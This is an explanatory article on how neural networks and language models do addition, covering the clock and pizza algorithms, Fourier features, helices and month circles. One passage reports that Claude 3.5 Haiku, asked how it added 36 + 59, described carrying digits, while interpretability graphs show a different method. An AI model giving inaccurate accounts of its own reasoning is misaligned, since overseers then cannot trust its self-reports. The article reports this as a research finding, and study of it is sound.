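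$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the same line as 210° but on the other side of the centre. The network therefore has to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

It can do this by doubling the angle, since 30° and 210° both double to 60°. Absolute values are enough for this, because

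$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

An MLP can compute an absolute value with two neurons, one active for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. For the midpoint (*x*, *y*), the network needs two numbers, one to stand in for the cosine of the sum's angle and the other for the sine:

$$|x| - |y| = 0.75 - 0.433 = 0.317$$

$$\frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1.183 - 0.317}{1.414} = 0.612$$

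The point (0.317, 0.612) lies at about 63°, close enough to 60° that candidate 2 gets the highest score. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place 8 and 6 on the circle | 240° and 180° | 240° and 180° |
| Combine them | Multiply sines and cosines: (0.5, 0.866), at 60° | Average: (−0.75, −0.433), at 210° |
| Find the angle of the sum | Already found | Take absolute values: about 63° |
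| Compare with the candidates | 2 scores 1, and 3 scores 0.87 | 2 scores 0.69, and 3 scores 0.61 |
| Add 8 and 2, which lie opposite each other | Works as usual | The midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores 0 |

The last row shows the main weakness of the pizza. Its score for candidate *c* is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock lacks the first factor, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles reduces this problem, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%.

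Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles at double the frequency. On a circle with 60-degree steps, 8 and 2 both lie at 120°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. These extra circles contributed little in the finished network, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that they mattered more early in training, before weight decay reduced them.

### How to tell a clock from a pizza

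The clock and pizza methods both start from a circle, so finding one in the embeddings doesn't show which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues used two other tests. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a candidate answer's score responds to a small change in each input's embedding. A pizza network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In a clock network, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Symmetricity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for a standard one.

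The second test, distance irrelevance, checks whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between *a* and *b*, as the first factor in the pizza formula implies. A low value means a strong dependence. The value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard network. When one circle was isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

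Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention was a blend of fixed and standard. Those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza method and those with mostly standard attention learned the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more standard attention to learn the clock method. Some networks may combine the two, using one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

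Many of the networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and how those networks add is still unclear. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. These counts suggest it is less universal, though some networks with imperfect circles may have failed the test because it was so strict.

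### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a large modulus with smaller ones that share no factors. For example, to compute 8 + 6 modulo 12, one can use the moduli 3 and 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either, and the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same is 2, so the answer is 2.

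A circle can narrow down the answer even when the modulus is a prime such as 113. At frequency 14, numbers 8 or 16 apart lie close together on the circle, so a neuron active for one is also active for the other. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency picks out a different group, and the right answer is the number in all of them.

The theory also explains why so few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random, with equal weights, for a modulus *n*. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m* if

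$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. This fits well with the three to five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus of a million, twelve would be enough. McCracken and colleagues also saw the number of frequencies grow logarithmically with the modulus in trained networks. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about *n*/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or a second layer changes this.

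This unification works by leaving out the detail that separates the clock from the pizza, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the detailed computation is also the same. They looked at the inputs to MLP neurons before the non-linear function. A clock should place these inputs on the edge of a circle, while a pizza should spread them over a disc. They found a disc in both types of network, including a supposed clock downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

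The disc is good evidence that attention does less of the multiplication than the clock account implies. It also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding of product terms after the MLP's non-linear function, which can create products from a sum. A network trained by He and colleagues does this without attention. They trained it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and then replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square, which give the same output for x and −x. Accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead used functions without this symmetry, such as the cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for a modulus of 23.

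But calling these "the same algorithm" is too strong. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results, gradient symmetricity clearly separates networks with standard attention from those with fixed attention, although distance irrelevance mostly doesn't. Some neurons in the standard networks also receive product terms directly, so attention does some of the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of all pairs in small batches, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% all at once, and these conditions could affect how much of the multiplication attention does. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes attention supplying products in another type of model, with one factor from the attention weights and the other from the value vectors. The networks probably share the circles and the final comparison but divide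 the multiplication between attention and MLP in different proportions.

### Why training leads to sines and cosines

These networks learn to use trigonometry without being programmed to. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives exact weights for a simple network that adds using cosine waves, which proves that such a solution exists but not that training should find it.

One explanation is based on the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) argues that training tends towards the widest margin possible for weights of a given size, and that in modular addition a network reaches this margin when each neuron is tuned to a single frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of *k* numbers, provided the network has at least 2²ᵏ⁻¹(*P* − 1)/2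 neurons, where *P* is the modulus. For a modulus of 113, that is 448 neurons for two numbers and 7,168 for four. A network may need fewer neurons than the proof requires.

The margin argument describes the solution training should reach, but not how training gets there. He and colleagues show that each neuron starts as a random mixture of frequencies, which then compete. A frequency grows fastest if it starts large and the neuron's input and output waves are already nearly aligned, so the random initial weights largely determine which frequency wins. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also predicts the order in which frequencies emerge.

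A more basic reason is the symmetry of the task. Adding 1 to an input always moves the answer by 1, so each row of the addition table is a shifted copy of the row above. Shifting a sine wave leaves its frequency unchanged. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* to show that training changes each frequency separately, to a good approximation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the results on single-frequency neurons to a wider class of operations with similar symmetry.

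These theories mostly cover two-layer networks without attention, and their results depend on their assumptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency, so the task alone doesn't force the tidy structure that Nanda and colleagues found. This doesn't contradict the margin results, which assume a wide network.

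### From small networks to models trained on text

Any model that represents two numbers as angles, including a language model, can add them in a single layer with the operations described here. *Alternating Gradient Flows* notes that other researchers have found similar Fourier features in language models that do arithmetic.

The frequencies and the reason for learning them may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. The small transformers did one task, addition modulo 113, and saw the same few thousand questions thousands of times. They had to treat 112 and 0 as neighbours because numbers wrap around after 112, which makes 70 + 60 equal 17. In most text, numbers don't wrap around, and 70 + 60 is 130.

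A circle in a language model's hidden states therefore doesn't show whether the model adds by rotation, by averaging, or without using that circle at all. The small networks suggest a test. A model that averaged around one circle of twelve months should have more trouble with "two months after August" than with "six months after August", because 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the clock. A model that multiplied sines and cosines would do no worse on the first question than on the second.

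## How do language models add two ordinary numbers in one pass?

Language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers as positions on circles, although ordinary sums don't wrap around. In several of these models, the hidden state at a number such as 36 contains the number's position on circles of different periods, along with a component that grows with the number's size. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about how a model gets from the circles for 36 and 59 to the answer 95.

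Most of the studies use models that read a small number as a single token, not as separate digits. Meta's Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, has one for every whole number up to 361. The token "36" therefore starts as an arbitrary label, as it does in the small networks. If the answer is also a single token, the model must produce the whole sum in one forward pass.

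### A line and several circles

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. They put the embeddings for 0 to 520 in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how much of the variation repeats with each period. Periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

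Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined such circles with a straight line. They modelled the hidden state at a number *a* as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

where *C* is a matrix of fitted weights. With one circle, the numbers would wind around the line like the coils of a spring, so they call the shape a helix. Their main version has four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nine numbers then stand in for a hidden state that in GPT-J has 4,096 entries.

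If a model adds by rotation, the angles of 36 and 59 on each circle should add up to the angle of 95:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | At or near 95 |

This method has no separate carrying step. The circle of period 100 turns by the whole of each number, so the 15 units from 6 + 9 take it past 90. The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, but the straight-line component could. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons in GPT-J whose effect on the scores of possible answers rises and falls with a period of about 200.

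A model could in principle add using only the number line, but this was inaccurate when Kantamneni and Tegmark tried it with GPT-J. They fitted a line to the model's representations of 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. For sums below 100, adding positions on the line gave the right number less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. A 1% error on a line is enough to turn 120 into 121, but the same relative error on a circle of ten digits doesn't change the digit, because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart.

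### Does the model use the circles?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching in GPT-J. In outline, they ran the model on a prompt such as "12+59=" and replaced the hidden state at 12 with the helix's prediction for 36. If the helix captures what later layers use, the score of 95 should rise. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts and took the best layer for each method:

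| What they inserted | Rise in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The real hidden state | 8.34 |
| The full helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The circles account for most of the helix's effect, and the line adds a little. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23, but it did worse than the nine directions along which the hidden states vary most for multiplying by 1.5, for whole-number division by 5 and for solving *x* − *a* = 0. GPT-J's number representations probably have further structure that addition doesn't need.

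*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that the circles represent individual digits instead. Levy and Geva trained one circular probe for each digit position in numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on 200 held-out numbers. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Accuracy in most other bases was below 20%. A probe trained to read the whole number from one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

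These results don't show that the model stores each digit separately, because a probe could also read the tens digit from a circle of period 100. On that circle, 36 lies at 129.6 degrees and 39 at 140.4 degrees, while a circle for the tens digit puts both at 108 degrees. If the probe turns the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lands within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit, which is close enough to pick the right digit. Whether the model stores digits separately matters for addition, because adding only the tens digits of 36 + 59 gives 3 + 5 = 8, and the model would still have to add the carry.

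Levy and Geva also edited how Llama 3 8B represents digits. They gave the model prompts of the form "375+0=" and rotated one digit half a turn around its circle at layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so rotating the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of the outputs counted as close to it. A similar edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer predictably, although most of the edits missed the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in other forms, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

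Models' mistakes support the same conclusion. When Llama 3 8B got a long sum wrong, the error was usually an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. It also chose the larger of two numbers about as accurately when they differed only in the units digit (94%) as when they differed only in the hundreds digit (92%). A model that compared the numbers as positions on a single line should do much worse when only the units differ.

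### Rough size and exact remainder

A network with both slow and fast waves could use the slow ones to estimate the sum and the fast ones to determine its last digit. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The tuned model answered 99.74% of its test questions correctly. When they applied the logit lens after each of the 48 layers, the leading answer between layers 20 and 30 was seldom exact but often within 10 of the sum.

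They then converted the output of each MLP and attention layer into scores for possible answers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 gave higher scores to numbers ending in 8. Most of the MLPs also gave higher scores to numbers near 108. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to single out 108.

To check that these waves matter, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow or the fast ones from the outputs of attention, of the MLPs, or of both. Their dividing line was a period of about 10. Accuracy changed as follows:

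| Outputs changed | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing slow waves from the MLPs made the model miss by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the last digit right, while removing fast waves from attention made it miss by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly finds the remainder. But in their results, once the fast waves are gone from attention, removing them from the MLPs too lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%, so the MLPs must supply some of the same information.

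Fine-tuning could have created part of this mechanism, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning. Using prompts with four worked examples, they found strong waves at similar periods. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they had only the answers, and every error was a multiple of 10. A model would make such errors if it computed the last digit correctly but misjudged the size of the sum. However, a person who forgets to carry also ends up 10 short, so the errors alone are weak evidence of how these models add.

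### How GPT-J builds the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark followed the calculation through GPT-J in more detail. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two inputs to the answer position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the answer tokens. At some layers, a nine-term helix for *a* + *b* described the useful part of the hidden state at the answer position better than the 27 directions in which that state varies most.

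Addition involves a small number of the model's components. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of its 28 MLPs gave 95%. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to get 80% of the prompts right when every other neuron was held at its average. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted combinations of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model performed roughly three-quarters as well as it did with the real inputs.

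The researchers call this the clock algorithm, after the rotation method in small networks, but their experiments don't establish that GPT-J uses that method. The clock multiplies sines and cosines, and they could not isolate that multiplication in GPT-J. Their patches show that the model uses circles for both the inputs and the sum. A network could also do this if it averaged the inputs, as the pizza method does, or looked up pairs of digits.

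Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the inputs and the sum in two other models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama, even though Llama was the best of the three at adding two numbers below 100. It scored 98.0%, against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. The researchers suspect that Llama's more complicated MLPs allow it to use other methods too.

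### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a different method to trace a sum through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that each activate for a recognisable kind of input. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features contribute to which others, and check parts of the graph by switching features on or off in the model.

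For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works with last digits. Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two results then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

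The estimate can be off by a few units and still lead to the right answer, because anything between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to the other candidates. The graph also needs no carry step, because the approximate path works with the size of the whole number, which already includes the effect of 6 + 9 on the tens.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph shows no such steps. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions. Nothing in that training would force its explanation to match its method, so a model's account of arithmetic it does without writing out steps is poor evidence of how it does it.

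The two paths closely resemble the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL. The step that handles the last digits looks more like a memorised table than a rotation, and a table of 100 digit pairs is small enough to learn. But the substitute model represents activity as a limited set of separate features, so a rotation around a circle of ten digits might also appear as a set of digit pairs. The graphs also hold fixed where each attention head attends, and they capture only part of what the model does.

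The digit-pair feature also became active outside written sums, in a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. This suggests that the model reuses the same mechanism wherever a text requires addition.

### Neurons as rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each favour some answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, using prompts that each contained one of the four basic operations. Most of their detailed results are for Llama3-8B, where a few attention heads copy the inputs to the answer position. A linear classifier can read the correct answer at that position only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

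In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of inputs, and many plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to only one of the two inputs, for example when the first number is even. These often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

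Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic test to sort the neurons into types, each defined by a rule. A neuron belonged to a type if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that the type's rule covers. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons fitted at least one type. The rules may still miss a good deal of the neurons' behaviour, because people chose the types and the overlap could be far from complete.

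The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts its rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues then chose neurons separately for each prompt, based on which rules its inputs and answer satisfy. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

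When the model got a sum wrong, the matching neurons together contributed somewhat less to the right answer, either because some failed to become active or because they raised the right answer's score too little. A lack of rules did not cause the errors, since these prompts had slightly more matching neurons than the prompts the model got right.

Much of the apparent conflict with the Fourier account comes from differences in how the two accounts describe the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For example, a neuron that is active for even numbers is responding to a wave of period 2. A rule for sums that end in 5 uses waves of period 10 and shorter, and a rule for a range of results can use slow waves or the line. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but think they are only part of a larger mechanism.

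Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out a general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they do, because the model forms a helix for the sum before converting it into an answer. But a large set of rules about last digits, even numbers and ranges would produce a very similar helix. The Fourier description is simpler for GPT-J, because nine terms replace many types of rule. The evidence is less clear for Llama, because its helix for the sum is weaker and some of its neurons have patterns unlike GPT-J's. However, Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups by period, which suggests something more organized than a collection of separate rules.

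### Why unrelated models learn the same periods

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. They found the same peaks in models that aren't transformers, in word vectors from the 2010s and even in counts of how often each number occurs in a collection of text. The peaks probably occur because people write round numbers more often than other numbers. Fu and colleagues show that a model can have these peaks without having organised its numbers in a useful way.

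Their proof uses a simple arrangement. Suppose that a model places each number on a line at

$$e(n) = (n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

where the second term is *B* times the number of complete tens. If *B* is 0.001, all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 6 lie between 6 and 6.1, and a linear probe can easily pick them out. If *B* is 20, they lie at 6, 26, 46 and so on, mixed in with the numbers that end in other digits. No linear probe can then identify more than 10.9% of the last digits, when guessing would get 10%. The pattern of period 10 is equally strong in both cases.

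The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several types of network, each with roughly 300 million parameters or somewhat fewer, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They measured how well a linear probe could read *n* mod *T* from the embeddings, on a scale that removes the benefit of guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

For the last digit, κ was 85% in the transformer and about zero in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. The LSTM nevertheless had the stronger peak at period 10. Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 were close to unreadable even in the transformer.

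They then changed the training text to see what the transformer learns from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but κ for the last digit fell to zero. When they swapped numbers between documents, so that the numbers no longer matched the words around them, κ was 29%. When they left the text intact but prevented any two numbers from influencing each other, κ was 45%. The transformer therefore learns the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

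These findings weaken any argument that rests on a Fourier peak alone. They weaken the studies of GPT-2-XL and GPT-J less, because those studies removed or replaced the waves and observed the effect on answers. However, those studies used older models. The evidence about how language models add comes from models released between 2019 and 2024, and GPT-J gets one in five two-digit sums wrong. Fu and colleagues' survey includes newer models such as Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both from 2025, but it examines how they represent numbers, not how they add them.

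### Carries and longer numbers

When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a single-token sum, the answer is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. If missed carries caused the low answers, those answers should occur mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. This doesn't rule out occasional missed carries, but it makes them an unlikely main cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the final step, where GPT-J's answer scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. A slight overall bias toward smaller numbers makes the low errors more common.

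Longer numbers are different, because they take several tokens and a carry has to pass between them. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, in groups of three digits per token. Each group of the answer satisfies

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where γᵢ is the carry from the group to the right, either 0 or 1. In 1,736 + 2,859, the right-hand groups add up to 1,595, so the model has to write 595 and carry 1. The left-hand group is then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which gives 4,595.

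Adding within each group is modular addition with a modulus of 1,000. After models were trained on this task, linear probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from their embeddings almost perfectly. When models were trained on sums that fit in a single token, the embeddings differed from one training run to the next, and probes for these remainders stayed near chance. The useful periods also depend on the base in which the numbers are written. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 had peaks at arbitrary periods and no readable remainders.

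Ordinary addition can produce circles because the numbers wrap around at every token boundary. The models trained on web text learned similar embeddings without practicing arithmetic. Those embeddings also helped in later training. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on six- and nine-digit sums, the one that had trained on normal text learned much faster than the one whose text had random numbers.

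The carry remains the hard part of a direct answer. A model that writes the leading group first has to know whether the groups to the right will carry into it before it has written them. In 1,499,999 + 2,500,001, the last group produces a carry that passes through the middle one, so lowering the final digit of either number by 1 would change the first digit of the answer from 4 to 3. Fu and colleagues' probes show that the embeddings are well suited to adding within each group, but not how the layers work out the carry γ.

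## Do language models go round a circle to work out months and weekdays?

Language models place months and weekdays on circles separate from the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 on which they place numbers. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by turning halfway around the month circle, much as a small transformer trained on modular addition rotates around its circles. The study that showed that language models use the calendar circles suggested that they might work this way. A later study of Llama-3.1-8B points to a different procedure, in which the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to "February" some layers later.

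### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for information that a model needs two or more directions to store. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Two directions are enough to rebuild any position on a circle, but both would have to be active for almost every weekday. Training penalises active directions, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each covering a short stretch. Neighbouring directions are similar, so grouping directions by similarity should put all the circle's directions in one cluster.

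This produced 1,000 clusters from about 25,000 directions in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues inspected about half of the clusters and found three clear circles, which showed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in order. They then inspected about 2,000 clusters from layer 8 of Mistral 7B and found weekdays and months again, but no other obvious example. The Mistral circles also had "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

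To find out whether models use these circles, they wrote prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven weekdays with offsets from 1 to 7 gave 49 questions, and twelve months with offsets from 1 to 12 gave 144. They took the highest-scoring weekday or month as the model's answer:

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
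| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle is not enough to calculate with it.

The larger models made different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early, and 13 of its 18 wrong weekdays were one day too early. These look like small errors in a calculation. Llama 3 8B answered "Tuesday" or "Thursday" in 18 of the 20 weekday questions it got wrong, whatever the correct day was, which looks more like a bias towards those words.

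Neither model could do the same arithmetic with bare numbers. Their accuracy was trivial on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) =". Feucht and colleagues later found the same weakness in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?" and accuracy was low for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they kept the sums as small as those in the calendar tasks, the model did worse than on calendar questions. So these models can't apply their method for months to remainders in general when asked.

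### Where the circles come from

A model can learn to represent the months as a circle without doing any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur near each other. In ordinary text, how strongly two months are associated depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so April and May are about as closely associated as September and October.

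For two words *i* and *j*, let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur near each other, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their separate probabilities. A standard measure of association is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This is zero if the words occur together only as often as they would by chance. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn a vector for each word from such associations alone. The main directions in these vectors are the strongest eigenvectors of the table *M*, which are patterns across the words that multiplying by *M* only rescales.

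For the twelve months, suppose that *M*ᵢⱼ equals *C*(*j* − *i*), a function of the interval only, and that an interval counts the same forwards and backwards. A wave that goes through one cycle per year is then an eigenvector:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}, \qquad \lambda = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}$$

The same holds for the sine, with the same λ. The embedding therefore contains a cosine and a sine of equal strength, which together place the months evenly around a circle. Waves that repeat two, three or more times a year are also eigenvectors. If the association fades exponentially with distance at a rate set by σ, the *n*-th wave has a size proportional to

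$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

This gets smaller as *n* grows, so the yearly wave dominates and a two-dimensional plot shows a circle.

The faster waves bend the circle into other dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the weekdays and months from layer 8 of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and both loops curved up and down along the third. They suggest that this bending is useful because it lets later layers extract more kinds of information with a weighted sum. A weighted sum of a flat circle's coordinates can only produce a wave with one cycle per year, so it can't, for example, separate odd months from even ones, which takes a wave with a period of two months.

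Karkada and colleagues tested their explanation on word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. When they removed every association between one month and another from the table of word associations, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

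Their proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers, although the predicted shapes also match the hidden states of large language models quite well. They left May out of the plot of the Wikipedia circle because "may" is also a verb. In a language model, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. A theory based on fixed associations can't explain this change.

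This origin explains why GPT-2 has good circles but gives random answers. It also makes a month circle weak evidence that a language model does modular arithmetic, since the model would have the circle even if nobody ever asked it to count months.

### Moving a month around the circle

Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether the circle affects the answer. They fitted a circular probe to the hidden states at the month or weekday token, using the five directions in which those states vary most. They then moved the hidden state to another month's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. This removes other information about the original month, so the answer can follow the new month only if later layers use the circle.

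They measured the effect by comparing the scores of the original answer and the new one, over 294 changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole hidden state, and usually more than replacing all five directions while leaving the rest alone. The effect disappeared after about layer 17, because by then attention heads had copied the month to the answer position.

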